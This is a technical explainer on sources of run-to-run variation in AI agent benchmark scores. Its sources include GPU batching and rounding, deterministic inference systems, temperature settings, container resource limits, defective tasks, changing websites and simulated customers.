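The lab attributes the differences to batching. A single request would leave most of a GPU idle, so the server processes several together as a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. Splitting is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The software may also switch to different processor instructions for small batches, which can change the order too.

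The calculation repeats exactly for a given batch, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The same prompt may share the GPU with three other requests at one moment and thirty at the next. The model's scores for the next token then differ slightly, and eventually two nearly tied tokens swap rank. After that the model continues a different text, and in an agent the change can affect the rest of the trajectory.

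In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows do not affect the first row's result, but some of its entries differed by as much as 1,669. Each entry was a sum of products as large as a million. The lab uses the term batch invariance for the missing property, which is that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. Servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips also lack it.

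Even on a private server, the batch size changes throughout a benchmark that runs many tasks in parallel, because some agents are waiting for a test to finish while others are calling the model. This is a likely reason the Qwen and DeepSWE agents varied at temperature zero on GPUs the researchers controlled.

Agents also send the model a growing conversation, and the server may have saved its intermediate results for the earlier part or may have to recompute them. The order of addition has to be the same in both cases. This is hardest in attention, the operation that combines information from all earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores are free, standard software gives each core 250 tokens, but it would divide them differently if the number of free cores changed. The lab fixes the size of the pieces instead, so that 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and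 one of 232.

The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They diverged further after that, and the most common text appeared only 78 times.

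The lab then replaced the standard kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. Only the kernels changed, so this is strong evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one prompt and one model.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* provides further support. It describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. LMSYS tested the smaller model Qwen3-8B under varying batch conditions, with 50 trials per test. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

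### Twelve hardware settings

Different texts can still earn the same score, so these experiments do not show how much benchmark results change. Yuan and colleagues measured the change in scores for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in each of the three number formats, using all twelve combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

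The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve settings, in percentage points, for two of the benchmarks. AIME'24 has 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

| Benchmark and number format | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
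|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 1.71 | 1.92 | 9.15 | 4.60 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 0 | 1.30 | 5.74 | 6.00 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

In FP32, each model's AIME'24 score was the same in all twelve settings. In BF16, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than nine points, even without random sampling. The length of its answers to a single AIME'24 problem also had a typical standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers differed between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

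The figure of 9.15 depends as much on the benchmark as on the arithmetic. One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so nine points is fewer than three problems. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.13 points, the maximum for independent results. The measured figure is therefore about as high as it could be. Perhaps it is a little high by chance, since results from twelve settings would also be compatible with a true value of about 6.5.

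With 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about one point. Repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified differ by a similar amount, one to two points, but the two figures measure different things. Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and gave the models no tools, while the SWE-bench agents used tools and ran repeatedly on the same setup. Yuan and colleagues also did not test much larger models, so the size of the effect in the systems that now lead agent benchmarks is unknown.

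It is also unclear which batch sizes make token probabilities vary least. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, but Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the choice of batch size to eliminate the effects of rounding.

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also affects scores averaged over many randomly sampled runs, but their evidence is weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score over 64 sampled runs of AIME'24 per setting varied more between settings in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37 points). They attribute this to the small number of problems. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

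### What exact repetition costs

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs compared with BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings. Both methods make token changes much rarer but cannot rule them out, because the order of addition still varies.

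Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation in order, but they give up the methods that make small batches fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, the open-source server program vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS cites the last result, which is 61.5% longer than normal, as the starting point for its own work. SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower than its normal mode on average, ranging from 24% to 46% across three workloads and two attention kernels. LMSYS used a different GPU and much longer texts, so better software may not explain the whole gap between 61.5% and 34%.

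In later measurements, the slowdown from deterministic inference varied widely with the situation. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when working through a large backlog of requests. When new requests kept arriving at 18 per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds instead of 2.8. *CoRun* (2026) measured single operations and found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36 times slower than the standard version. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested larger models spread over several GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes.

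Many agent benchmarks limit the time for each step or attempt, so a server several times slower could make otherwise successful attempts time out. A research team may not mind waiting all night instead of an afternoon for results, but the score, though repeatable, would be lower than the agent would get on a faster server.

Xin and colleagues argue that most of this slowdown is avoidable. They point out that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary because the server program switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes only the few values that this choice depends on. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal modes.

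LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and corrects their mistakes afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way. It then feeds these tokens back through the model in a batch of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order, and checks whether the same tokens come out. The server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small errors in the originals could affect later tokens.

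This is practical because a model can check many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new tokens one at a time, and because mismatches are rare. The server had to regenerate 11% of tokens in the worst of eight workloads and less than 3% in most of the others.

LLM-42 can also apply the check to selected requests only. With eleven requests running at once, SGLang's normal mode produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, reducing the total to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911. When every request needed the check, as in a benchmark run, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. All these tests used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

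Two other systems keep the batch shape constant, which works because most standard kernels compute the same result for a token wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. CoRun pads smaller batches. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for requests that need reproducible outputs, but doesn't guarantee the same outputs if someone reruns those requests with a different batch size.

Most of these systems rely on tests to show that outputs repeat, but 50 identical outputs cannot rule out a rare exception. *Vosti* (2026) therefore uses formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software, to show that each request's result does not depend on batching, how the server splits long prompts or whether it reuses stored results. The proof relies on stated assumptions about the kernels and the server program.

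Deterministic modes have also reached production software. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels, partly so that its models would compute the same numbers in training and in use, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. SGLang's deterministic mode at first did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it was deterministic on at most two GPUs. The documentation for vLLM's equivalent feature, *Batch Invariance*, now lists several large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. As of November 2026, vLLM still described the feature as beta and warned that it may reduce speed.

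### Other machines and hosted models

Batch invariance makes a result independent of the other requests on the same machine, but not of the machine itself. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, the software library its code uses, may return different values, even though each setup's values are perfectly repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports similar guidance from PyTorch itself. With the right settings, training can be repeatable on one platform and one release of the software, but the project does not generally guarantee that a GPU and an ordinary processor will give exactly the same results.

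The number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs compute parts of each sum and then add the parts together, so the order may differ between two GPUs and four. vLLM adds the parts from a given set of GPUs in a fixed order, so repeated runs on that set agree. Two teams with the same model and deterministic software may still get different trajectories if one has newer GPUs. To repeat a run token for token, the second team needs the original model files, software versions, number format, and type and number of GPUs.

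Users of a hosted model can't meet these conditions. Whoever starts the server decides whether it runs deterministically, by adding an option to SGLang's launch command or setting an environment variable for vLLM. A customer of a commercial service sends a prompt, a temperature and sometimes a seed, but can't control the batch, the kernels or the hardware, any of which the provider can change between runs.

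Setting a seed doesn't help at temperature zero because greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only best-effort repeatability, since their systems may change. A provider could offer exact repetition as an option for individual requests, as LLM-42 does, but it would still have to keep the old hardware and software available for as long as anyone wanted to repeat a result.

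If a server computes the same scores every time, a seed can make its outputs repeatable at any temperature. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed to calculate a random-looking number *g* for each token, then picks the token with the largest *z*/*T* + *g*, where *z* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. Because the values of *g* follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. The same input and seed always produce the same token, and a different seed produces a fresh sample. An evaluator with such a server can therefore repeat a run exactly at temperature 0.7 or 1, not only at zero.

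## Should a benchmark set the temperature to zero?

On a deterministic server, a fixed seed gives exact repeats without temperature zero. But most benchmarks run on ordinary servers or hosted models, where no setting guarantees exact repeats. Temperature zero still has some uses there, but it can change how well an agent performs, and several leading models no longer accept it.

### Tracing a failure

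Setting the temperature to zero makes it easier to find out why an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on another. At temperature 1, the most likely reason is that the model sampled different tokens, which makes every other cause hard to detect. At temperature zero, the reason must be rounding, a change to the model service, or something in the machines and websites the agent uses. If the server is also batch-invariant and nobody has changed its hardware or software, rounding is ruled out too, and an engineer can start by checking the environment.

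*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, for example when a registry contradicts the document they are supposed to summarise. Its tools always return the same result for the same state and input, so any difference in behaviour between runs comes from the agent. The team also sets the temperature to zero wherever a model allows it, which removes deliberate sampling.

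Temperature zero also keeps two attempts identical for longer. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. For Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues found a smaller shift, from token 9 to token 32. These delays are too short to help much when comparing two long logs.

Fixing the temperature beforehand also makes a benchmark fairer, but any value works as well as zero for this purpose. If teams can choose their own temperature, they can try five values and publish the best result, even when only one attempt per task counts. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares ten models in seven harnesses, uses 1.0 throughout.

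### An eleven-point drop

The 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified also show how temperature zero affects the average score. Each average in the table comes from ten runs.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Average score at that temperature | Average score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
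| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.4 |

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points or less, so chance cannot explain DeepSWE-preview's losses of 11.0 and 15.2 points. Devstral-2's changes are easily small enough to be due to chance, and Qwen3-32B's drop of 1.6 points with R2E-Gym is borderline.

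Devstral-2 could not change much, because it normally runs at a temperature of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, a token whose score is one point ahead of its only alternative has a probability of over 99%. The model with the highest recommended temperature lost the most, but with only three models, nobody can tell whether that is because of the temperature or because of how each model was trained.

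The drop is large enough to reverse a comparison. At the recommended temperatures, the further training that turned Qwen3-32B into DeepSWE-preview appears to add 10.5 points with R2E-Gym. At temperature zero, the trained model scores 3.1 points below the original, so a reader who saw only those scores would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced exploration, since random choices lead this model to solutions it would otherwise miss. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which need not belong to the most probable course of action. Suppose a model starts a repair by editing the code straight away with a probability of 40%, or by reading the tests first with a probability of 60%, split equally between three phrasings. Sampled attempts read the tests first 60% of the time, while greedy attempts never do. If reading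 the tests first solves the task and editing straight away fails, greedy decoding lowers the success rate from 60% to zero. If the reverse is true, it raises the rate from 40% to 100%. Greedy decoding can therefore raise or lower a model's overall benchmark score, and the effect may differ between models.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Bjarnason and colleagues did not examine how the failed greedy attempts ended. Some of those attempts may have got stuck in repetition.

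Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. The run-to-run standard deviation was unchanged in two of the six pairings and higher at zero in the other four. Pooled over all six, it was about 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at zero. If the ratio of the standard deviation at zero to that at the recommended temperature is the same for every pairing, its 95% interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.58. The runs therefore don't establish that temperature zero increases the spread, but they rule out a large reduction for these agents.

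Greedy decoding would reduce the spread only if it made the results of individual tasks more certain. It doesn't necessarily do that, because rounding can still make two attempts diverge, and one may then succeed where the other fails, as in the Django example.

### Endless repetition

Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. A phrase that has already appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Suppose each token of a 20-token phrase now has a probability of 99%. With sampling at temperature 1, the model completes another copy with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so it would typically escape after five or six copies. A greedy decoder would never escape, because it always picks the most likely token, and rounding errors are far too small to change which token that is. Sampling can still produce long loops. If the probability of each token has risen to 99.99%, the model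 will repeat the phrase about 500 times on average before it escapes.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* (November 2025) strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning.

The developers of the open-weight models in the table recommend temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, not zero. Qwen3-32B's developers also recommend limiting sampling to the 20 most probable tokens (top-k) and, within those, to the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability (top-p). These limits remove most of the very unlikely tokens that make high temperatures risky, but leave reasonable ones to sample from.

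*ToolFailBench* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 1,000 tool-use tasks at temperature zero and again at a higher temperature. At the higher temperature, the number of attempts that degenerated into repetition fell from 34 to 22, while the main measure of correct tool use hardly changed, from 75.47% to 75.60%. If the two counts are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence that a higher temperature reduces repetition. The nearly unchanged score is better evidence that temperature need not matter much for overall results on short tasks, though an agent that works for hundreds of steps has many more opportunities to get stuck.

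Loops also waste more tokens and time in a long unattended run. *ToolFailBench* limits each reply to 1,024 tokens, so a loop soon ends. *OR-License* (2026), in which agents solve planning problems for businesses, allows Claude Opus 5 up to 128,000 tokens per reply. With nobody watching, a model stuck in a loop could reach a limit that large or use up the whole attempt's time, and the benchmark would record an ordinary failure.

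### Models without a temperature setting

Several leading models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and the server returns an error for some values. The same restriction applies to Claude Opus 5. Google has deprecated all three settings, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its service ignores them for now and will return an error in future model generations. These models also don't support setting top-k to 1, which is another way to request greedy decoding.

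OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models also run at a fixed temperature. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests models in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, found that the provider locks it at 1.0. Open-weight models generally still let users set the temperature. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran Kimi-K3 at temperature zero but Claude Opus 4.8 at its default of 1.

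Some models ignore a temperature setting without returning an error to alert the tester. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 does this and gives a similar notice for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, an unsupported penalty on repeated words causes an error, but an unsupported temperature does not. A team can therefore, in good faith, write "temperature 0" in its settings file and its paper for a run that used the provider's default.

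CRM-Agent-Bench set the temperature to zero "where supported", and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 came first and second. Both systems probably ran at their providers' defaults, because Google's change covers all Gemini releases after 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's restriction covers Opus 5. If so, their fairly steady scores over three runs are evidence about default sampling, not temperature zero.

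AgentAbstain set the temperature to zero but lists the GPT-5 family, five of its 17 models, as an exception that ran at the provider's default. Its top two agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 59.5% of task pairs correct, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 59.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably ran at zero, against Google's advice for Gemini 3, while the setting would have had no effect on Opus 4.7. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does better at its default temperature, the near-tie may be a result of the temperature rule.

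Some benchmarks openly use different temperature settings for different agents. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on copies of websites. Three small agents ran at temperature zero, the larger Qwen3.5 ran at 0.7 to follow its developers' official implementation, and the agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no listed temperature. The small agents, which scored between 34% and 37%, can be compared with one another because they ran at the same temperature, but differences between their scores and those of the other three agents may partly reflect the settings.

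The harness can change the temperature as well. In *V³AST-Bench*, most harnesses build their own requests, so Claude Opus 4.8 ran with different settings in different harnesses. In one comparison, the model caused harm in 27% of runs without adaptive thinking, which lets it decide how long to reason, and in 23% of runs with it. But the temperature also changed, so the study could not separate the two effects.

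When a model has no temperature setting, evaluators still have to choose how much it reasons. *OR-License* leaves the temperature blank for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and lists their reasoning levels instead, "xhigh" and "high". A team that doesn't specify a level can end up comparing models at different ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium.

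### Recommended settings, fixed seeds and repeated greedy runs

For a score meant to guide users, the best choice is usually to run the agent several times at the developer's recommended setting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents gather evidence before they act, uses the providers' default sampling settings for its GPT and Claude models and makes three attempts at each case. It also keeps each model's settings the same in both harnesses it compares. Readers can use such a test to estimate how well the agent does in normal use and, with enough runs, how much its score varies.

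If each model runs at its recommended settings, the temperatures may differ, so a gap in their scores reflects the settings as well as the models. A buyer who will use those settings needs that comparison, but a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a training method may not. Repeating runs matters more than the choice of default temperature. *Harness-Bench* ran every combination once at temperature 1.0 because of the cost, and acknowledges that it would need repeated runs to measure variability.

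A fixed seed is useful mainly for checking a published run token for token on a deterministic server. Hosted models give much weaker guarantees. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as best-effort, with no guarantee of determinism, and *ToolFailBench*, which used seed 42 wherever possible, notes that Anthropic offers no seed.

Even if a seed makes a run perfectly reproducible, it yields only one sample of what the agent might do. Ten runs with the same seed on a deterministic server would have a standard deviation of zero, even if the seed was a lucky one. So would ten greedy runs, although a harmless change to a prompt's wording could change the trajectories and the score. To estimate pass@1 at the recommended temperature, the evaluator has to average results over several seeds. Giving two agents the same seed doesn't make them equally lucky, because the same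 random numbers apply to different choices as soon as their texts differ.

Running an agent repeatedly at temperature zero measures its average greedy performance and how much its score varies for reasons other than sampling. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero in their study of agent reliability. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use tools, averages four greedy trials on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench but uses a temperature of 0.6 on two other tool-use benchmarks. It therefore tests the same models under different conditions across the three benchmarks.

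Runs at temperature zero are the right test for a firm that will deploy its agent at that setting, but a poor guide to any other setting unless someone has checked that temperature makes little difference. Ten runs are enough to establish that DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solves about 20% of the tasks at temperature zero, yet a user who ran it at 1.0, as its developers advise, could expect about 31%.

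## How much do machines, websites and graders add?

An agent could get different scores on different days even if its model always computed the same next token for the same input, because the score also depends on the rest of the test setup. A command that works on one computer may run out of memory on another, a shopping website may have changed its prices, and a second language model that plays the customer or grades the work may respond differently next time.

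Some of these influences vary at random from run to run, while others shift all of a team's runs in the same direction. Suppose the score in run *r* is

*Y*ᵣ = *A* + *b* + *e*ᵣ

where *A* is the agent's average score in some reference setup, *b* is the constant difference between that setup and the team's own, and *e*ᵣ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of *R* independent runs then has a standard deviation of σ/√*R* around *A* + *b*. If σ is 1.5 points, as is typical on SWE-bench Verified, 25 runs reduce the noise to 0.3 points. But if the team's machines cost the agent 6 points, they still cost it 6 points in the average of 25 runs, and the narrow error bar gives no hint of it.

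A constant difference that affects two agents equally does not change the gap between their scores, because subtracting one score from the other removes it. It matters when the scores being compared come from different setups, or when one agent is more sensitive to the setup than the other.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured such a difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The company had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and that errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which attempts run, were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

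The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary peak in memory use could end an attempt. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

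Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from strictly enforced limits to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points overall (p < 0.01).

Increasing the resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing the resources further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes would account for less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from approaches that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

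One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. The limit therefore penalises some models more than others, so *b* no longer cancels when models are compared. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several Claude models, though its size varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

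This example also shows that infrastructure errors are hard to define. The test infrastructure is at fault when a momentary peak in memory use causes a crash, but the agent is partly responsible if it chose a needlessly heavy library. Excluding every memory crash from the score would favour the agents that use memory most carelessly.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, the average score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If results there vary as much as in the 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about one point, so this gain alone is weak evidence of a real effect. However, the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely.

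Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both the reserved amount and the limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. A limit of three times the reserved amount met this condition on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

Anthropic's staff also had the impression that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy, but they have not measured this. Such an effect would be constant across runs made in one evening. Averaging can reduce it only if a team spreads its runs over different times and days.

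### Faults in 28 of 89 tasks

A missing program can change a score. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, adapted all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 environments to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Among other changes, it installed a standard utility that the agent had crashed without. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the same benchmark, reports that these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

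For the audit, AI agents examined each task along with past trajectories and users' complaints, reran the reference solution, and proposed repairs for the benchmark's maintainers to review. People and language models had checked the tasks before release, yet the audit found defects in 28 of them. In 16, the instructions and the tests did not match. In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks depended on something that had changed since release, such as a software package or a web page, and eight had an unsuitable environment, for example too little memory. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

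Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains the repairs. The table shows pass rates averaged across all the agents tested for the six repaired tasks with the clearest changes.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

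In the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the tests rejected. More runs of version 2.0 would not have corrected this, because the same tests would have kept rejecting those solutions. In the last task, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer, so it had accepted wrong ones. Fixing this made the task harder.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Summing the changes for all 28 tasks and dividing by 89 gives an average gain of about 4.2 points. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points according to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026), and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost a little, since they rarely solve hard tasks even when the tests are fair. The order of the 19 agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). The old version could therefore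 tell strong agents from weak ones, but could not separate those ranked close together. Some of the movement must also come from ordinary run-to-run variation, because each task is worth 1.1 points.

Before analysing why attempts failed, Buchanan and colleagues had to discard roughly 27% of attempts because of faults in the test machinery, such as crashed containers, failed logins and interruptions at the model provider.

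Terminal-Bench is probably not unusual in having defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues applied their method to 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection then in development that drew on 29 benchmarks. The method flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them. The reviewers also found faults that the method had missed, including a grader that ran the agent's program twice.

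Repairs to a benchmark can make scores from before and after incomparable. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a version numbering scheme that shows how much evaluators must redo. A change in the first number means the tasks or resources have changed, so evaluators must rerun their agents. After a change in the second number, they need only regrade saved results, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

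### The same patch on different processors

Speed tests depend even more directly on the machine. In GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, agents try to make existing software run faster. Their results are compared with the original code and with a reference patch, which is the improvement the project's own developers made. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, replayed all 740 reference patches without an agent or model.

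They used four types of Google Cloud machine with the same memory and number of virtual processors, but different generations of Intel and AMD chips. Each patch ran in three rounds on each machine, for a total of twelve replays. The table shows how many patches were faster than the original code every time, and how many met the rule the benchmark had originally used to accept the task.

| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
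|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did badly because its typical patch made almost no difference to speed, so even small fluctuations could hide or reverse the improvement. Its measurements were less noisy than those of the other two benchmarks, with running times for a typical patch varying by 1.41 percentage points across the replays. GSO's patches usually save a great deal of time, but its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, so one slow test on one machine is enough for a patch to fail.

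More repetitions on one machine would help confirm a small but real improvement, but they wouldn't resolve a case where the patch is faster on an old processor and no faster on a new one. Chen and colleagues did not rerun the agents, so their counts show how unstable the benchmark's measurements are, but not how much any agent's score would change.

The scoring rule can magnify this variation. On SWE-fficiency, a submission's ten lowest-scoring tasks carry 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. Chen and colleagues found that a rule with a milder penalty changed the rank of six of eight submissions.

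### Websites that change

Benchmarks that use the live web depend on servers that the evaluators don't control. An early Terminal-Bench task asked agents to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025) recall in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that a solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences.

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of time on scores. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. A language model checks the agent's claims against the web pages the agent cites, as they stand at the time of grading. The researchers graded one saved set of agent outputs three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Over that time, prices, review counts and available dates had changed.

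Huang and colleagues found no such systematic decline when they ran three agents afresh 30 days after a first run and graded both runs promptly. The agents also stayed in the same order. An agent that reads the current pages can give the current answer, so on a benchmark like this the delay between running and grading matters more than the date of the run.

Fixed reference answers also cause problems for fresh runs. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 public tasks and found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition. For another 16, the testers could not reach the sites from their network, although a team elsewhere might have been able to. Repeating the run from the same office would have produced the same failures.

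Tasks expire fairly quickly. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports that within three months, seven Mind2Web-Live tasks had become impossible and the recorded route through the website had changed in eleven more. *WebForge* (2026) cites a loss of 12% of sampled tasks within a year.

Evaluators often drop expired tasks, but this can raise the score, just as excluding infrastructure errors can. *RMSWeb* (2026) removed 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites. It ran every model on the same remaining tasks in the same period, so comparisons within the study are fair, but comparisons with a team that removed different tasks or tested in another month are not.

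### Simulated customers

In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, an agent serves customers of a company such as a shop, an airline or a telephone provider, and a language model plays the customer, following private instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in the same 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending only on which model played the customer, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the shop tasks.

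Each combination ran only once, but luck cannot explain a range this wide. If the tasks are independent, the difference between the highest and lowest averages has a standard deviation of at most about 3 points.

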